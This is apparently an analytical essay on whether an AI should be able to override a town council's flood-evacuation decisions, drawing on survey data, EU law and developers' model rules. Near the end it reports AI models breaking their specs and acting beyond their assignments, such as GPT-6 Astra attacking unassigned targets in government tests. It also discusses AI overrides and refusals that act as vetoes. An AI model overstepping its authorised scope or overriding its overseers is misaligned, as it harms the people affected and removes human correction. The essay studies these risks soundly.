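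The central bank is closer to the dam system than the constitutional court is. The British government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it, just as a council could set the acceptable level of danger and leave the forecast to an AI. A constitutional court, which has to interpret rights that people disagree about, would be a much poorer model for an AI because its authority depends partly on hearing both sides and publishing reasons that other lawyers can criticise.

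Judges and central bankers also live under their own decisions. Judges are subject to the law they interpret, and central bankers pay the same prices as everyone else. They disagree among themselves and often publish their dissents, so outsiders can see when a decision was close. A town could partly copy this openness by making the AI report its probabilities and running a second, independently built model alongside it, but the AI would still not share the risk faced by people who live below the dam.

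Some unelected bodies are harder to dismiss or reform than others. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single 12-year term, and the British Parliament could take back control of interest rates from the Bank of England with an ordinary law. The European Central Bank's independence is set out in treaties that can be changed only if all the member states agree. So some democracies already tolerate unelected power that voters can barely control, but this does not make it a good model for AI. Danaher regards existing deference to experts as a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can.

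An AI would be easier to dismiss than a judge in one way, because a town could end its contract without proving misconduct. But the town would need someone able to take over. Other economists can always run a central bank, whereas a town that had relied on an AI for ten years might have nobody left with practice in handling a flood. Every available replacement AI might also use the same underlying model. Viehoff observes that people who design an institution to last for decades may select for the wrong qualities, because its problems will change. He thinks this is much less of a problem for voters who choose someone for a few years. That is a good reason to give an AI short terms that end unless the town renews them.

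The greatest difference is how quickly people can correct a mistake. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee meets eight times a year, so it can usually reverse a bad decision before all the damage is done. Parliament can often rewrite a law after a court has struck it down. But if an AI wrongly keeps people below a failing dam, they need someone who can overrule it before the dam breaks, because the power to dismiss it the following week will not help them.

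## What the public accepts and what current rules require

Most survey respondents want humans to keep the final decision, and European law and the main AI developers' rules largely support this. These opinions and rules affect what a town could do today, but they don't determine whether an override would be right.

### Forecasting is popular, governing is not

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked American adults how much of a role AI should play in several areas, including "making decisions about how to govern the country". For each area, Pew asked about half of its 5,023 respondents. The table gives percentages.

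| Role for AI | Big | Small | None | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |

If people feel the same way about floods, most would welcome an AI's forecast of the water level but not an order from it to stay put. However, Pew's question does not mention accuracy, so some people may have said no only because they expect AI to govern badly.

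In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One of the most popular explanations was that people should decide because the decisions affect them and not the AI.

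The same round suggests that people dislike having anyone decide for them. Only 3.7 per cent preferred to have an AI make community decisions on their behalf, and only 8.4 per cent preferred a human. About half (49.7 per cent) preferred to decide for themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. The organisers recruited participants online, and 67 per cent were under 35, so these figures do not represent any country's population.

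The question closest to overriding comes from the 2025 rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome, and that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. Agnew, the organisation's research director, gives 37 per cent for a similar question about government representatives, and the ninth round found 36.6 per cent. Either the wording made a large difference or one of the figures is wrong, so the 58 per cent should be treated with caution.

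People are more willing to give AI a share of a decision than all of it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of participants approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight and politicians the rest. In the earlier calculation with eleven independent councillors, the town did best when the AI had two votes out of thirteen, or about 15 per cent, so the public might accept a larger share for AI than accuracy could justify. However, support in a survey may not translate into votes. An "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, lost support over successive elections and received 516 votes in 2022.

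Attitudes also differ between countries. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, people were more favourable to AI helping members of parliament than to AI or robots deciding instead of them, and resistance to the latter was especially strong in the UK. *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (Protothema, 2021) reports a survey by IE University in Spain in which most Europeans liked the idea of replacing some members of parliament with algorithms, but 69 per cent of people in the UK opposed it, compared with 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany.

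Many people doubt that governments will keep humans in charge. In a 2025 survey across OECD member countries, reported in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), an average of 37 per cent of people were confident that government agencies using AI would keep human oversight and final authority in critical areas, and 36 per cent were not. About 35 per cent were not confident that agencies would achieve any of the six outcomes in the survey. This share exceeded 40 per cent in several countries, including Estonia, Norway and the UK, while people in Korea and Switzerland were more optimistic.

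### Why people object

In the nine studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. A belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel partly explained the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice, or making it seem more expert, showed some promise in reducing the aversion but did not remove it.

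Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich found a similar result for public administration in a German experiment, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises. People considered fully automated decisions illegitimate, but were more accepting of AI that supported a human decision-maker.

Both studies came before modern chatbots, but distrust of machines' moral judgement has lasted. In a spring survey of 1,099 US adult citizens by YouGov (2026), 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64 per cent did not trust it much or at all. The answers about humans deciding on people's behalf suggest that people also object for reasons that don't depend on the machine's mind.

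### A popular AI can still lack the right to decide

Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI, a new study* (2025), a press release about the UK and Japan survey, says that "legitimacy is what matters most" to voters and warns that governments will lose trust if they lose public consent. This conflates two kinds of legitimacy that Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. A system is descriptively legitimate if the public believes its power is justified, and normatively legitimate if its power really is justified. A survey measures only descriptive legitimacy.

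The two can differ because people may be mistaken about the facts. Stone and Mittelstadt's examples include Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct became public. They think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems because companies often keep the workings secret, the use of data makes the systems seem objective, and people stop questioning a system once it becomes part of daily life. For example, if the dam AI sends reliable weather alerts for five years, residents may stop asking who gave it power over evacuations.

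Unpopularity does not prove illegitimacy either. A court may be right to protect an unpopular defendant even if most people want her convicted.

Stone and Mittelstadt also warn against treating accuracy or fairness as legitimacy, the same gap that separates the second and fourth premises of the argument for overriding. Another concern is that when a court adopts a company's risk score, the company gains influence over who goes to jail, although nobody elected it or appointed it as a judge. Stone and Mittelstadt find individual consent often inadequate as a justification because people seldom understand these systems or are able to avoid them. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

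The town's vote in January to let the AI block evacuations would be an authorisation of this kind, but a survey with the same result would not, because people answering a survey are not giving anyone power. A council can still learn from surveys that residents are likely to disobey, and the results can put pressure on officials to justify or remove a system.

### The power to reverse a machine's output

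The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including marking students' work, dispatching emergency services, helping judges to apply the law, and acting as a safety component in a water supply. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

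If the dam system counts as high-risk, an evacuation veto that nobody could reverse would very probably breach this rule. But Article 14 does not require that the council have the power to reverse it. A technician at the supplier might have that power while eleven elected councillors had none. The rule therefore protects human control of the machine better than a group's control of its own decisions.

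The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each checker misses one false match in five and their errors are independent, only one in twenty-five will get past both, but the second check adds nothing if both people simply trust the machine.

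These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 is therefore not yet binding. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

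Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

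Whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply depends largely on how "solely" is interpreted. In August 2020, the UK's data protection regulator reported Ofqual's position that its grading model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Yet in most larger classes, the model's grades had replaced the teachers' grades. The EU's highest court took a stricter view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice. By that reasoning, a council that always approved an AI's list of whom to rescue first might not count as the real decision-maker.

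The GDPR covers such a list because it uses personal data, like health records. If an order to a whole district were based only on water gauge readings, it would probably fall outside Article 22, although it could affect residents just as much. Neither article exempts a system merely because its judgements are better than people's.

### Can people do the overseeing?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies on human oversight. Green argues that these policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, but that people often struggle to tell when it is wrong and can make matters worse when they correct it. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe and by shifting blame to the official who failed to catch its mistake.

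The evidence from bail courts partly supports him. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, though a few did better. Some people can therefore oversee some systems, but lawmakers cannot assume that whoever gets the job will be able to do it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that oversight can work if organisations design it properly. They accept that it fails easily and can create an illusion of control. An overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Before the first 737 MAX crash, pilots had a switch that would stop the MCAS software but didn't know the software existed.

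Gaube and colleagues also point out that people can oversee an AI system without catching each error as it happens. One person may check individual outputs while others look for patterns over weeks or make sure that the operator follows the rules. In the town, an engineer could compare the AI's forecasts with gauge readings throughout the winter and find a fault that no councillor would notice at two in the morning. This is a sensible division of work, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes a framework and does not test whether it reduces harm.

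Green would require a public body to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the body could adopt it. Defenders of Article 14 could say that it already implies something similar, since it requires oversight to be effective. On that reading, evidence that people cannot oversee a system would be a reason to keep it off the market.

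A supporter of overriding could draw the opposite conclusion from Green's evidence. If human checks achieve little, removing them would lose little and might save time. That follows only if the AI alone does better than people alone, and whether it does will differ between a well-tested flood forecast and a weak risk score. Removing the checks would also leave residents without anyone who could respond to news of a jammed gate.

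### What developers tell their models

Developers' rules for their models also affect what an AI would do if it disagreed with the council. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude AI models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, including ones it would not make, but may voice concerns. It should also avoid weakening the institutions through which people debate and govern themselves.

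Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should keep a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude thinks something is seriously wrong, it should normally raise the concern or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic reasons that Claude may know little about the wider situation, may be unable to check a claim or consult a colleague, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke such action. It adds that a line of reasoning can seem sound at each step and still lead to a harmful conclusion, and that because many copies of Claude run at once, they can repeat the same mistake in many places.

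Anthropic says Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but should not lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down or retrained. This holds even if Claude is confident, and even if it is right. Anthropic's stated reason is that people cannot yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to tell justified confidence from a dangerous error.

The earlier calculation for unequal stakes shows how strong that reason can be. If an override by a subtly flawed AI does 20 times as much harm as one by a sound AI does good, allowing overrides does more good than harm on average only if the chance that the AI is flawed is below about 4.8 per cent. Even if an AI is sound and correctly assesses itself as sound, the town could still be right to forbid overrides, because it has no way to be 95 per cent sure that the AI is sound.

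OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, takes a similar position but bases it on a ranking of instructions, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. The model should not pursue goals of its own beyond those instructions, or act on its own to enforce law or morality. It may point out a likely mistake but should leave the choice to the person. OpenAI says it aims to keep the model's commitments clear to people. When a model works independently, it should stay within a scope that people have agreed, including a point at which it must stop or ask for renewal. A town could make an emergency power expire in the same way.

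### The cost of an obedient AI

One objection is that an obedient AI will carry out a group's errors. If six frightened councillors order everyone onto a dangerous road, an AI that follows these rules might warn them and then help send the order. Milli and colleagues' model of obedience supports this objection, because in it a robot that always obeys imperfect people gives up some benefit. Anthropic accepts that its policy will lead to worse outcomes in cases where acting against people would have been right, but argues that the alternative is too dangerous for now.

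The rules do allow some refusals. Anthropic notes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and wants Claude to refuse as one of those people might. That is a good safeguard against a coup, but it protects poorly against honest mistakes, because Claude may have no strong reason to refuse a lawful evacuation order based on a rumour. If the AI did refuse and the town had no other way to send the order, the refusal would be a veto. The town should therefore keep sirens and telephones that do not depend on the AI.

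The developers' rules are also less strict about overriding human decisions than they appear. They forbid an AI to take power that nobody gave it, but they do not clearly forbid a town to give it some. If residents voted to give an AI a veto that expired after six hours, it could block an evacuation during that time without exceeding its authority.

It is less clear whose correction the AI should accept. In a conflict over safety, Anthropic's constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. The company says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and it does not claim special wisdom. But a company that residents did not choose could then have the final human say, which is Stone and Mittelstadt's concern about suppliers.

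### Whether models follow their rules

AI models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on more than 100 published rules. In the main comparison, each company's own model answered the prompts and judged whether the answers complied with that company's rules. Anthropic's model complied 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

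The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these figures are not rates of misconduct in everyday use. Averaging the verdicts of three companies' models gave results similar to those from models judging themselves, though self-judging might be expected to raise scores. The models were older, and the rules included Anthropic's 2023 constitution and a set Google published in 2022, so the scores do not show how well current models follow the documents described above.

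Some of the failures came from the rules. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm but also to offer only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. An AI that strictly followed such a rule during a flood might withhold the instructions residents needed most.

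SpecEval tested written answers, but an AI with power over evacuations would also act. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, the UK AI Security Institute tested how the model acts. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated and the testers had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards, so ordinary users would not see such rates. But the comparison does not support the hope that more capable models will automatically be better at staying within their limits.

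In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that the problem persists in the newest systems and that testing can reveal it before release. A town that gave an AI a veto for six hours could not rely on written instructions alone to end that veto. It would need a cut-off that the AI could not block, to disconnect it from the sirens and the message service.
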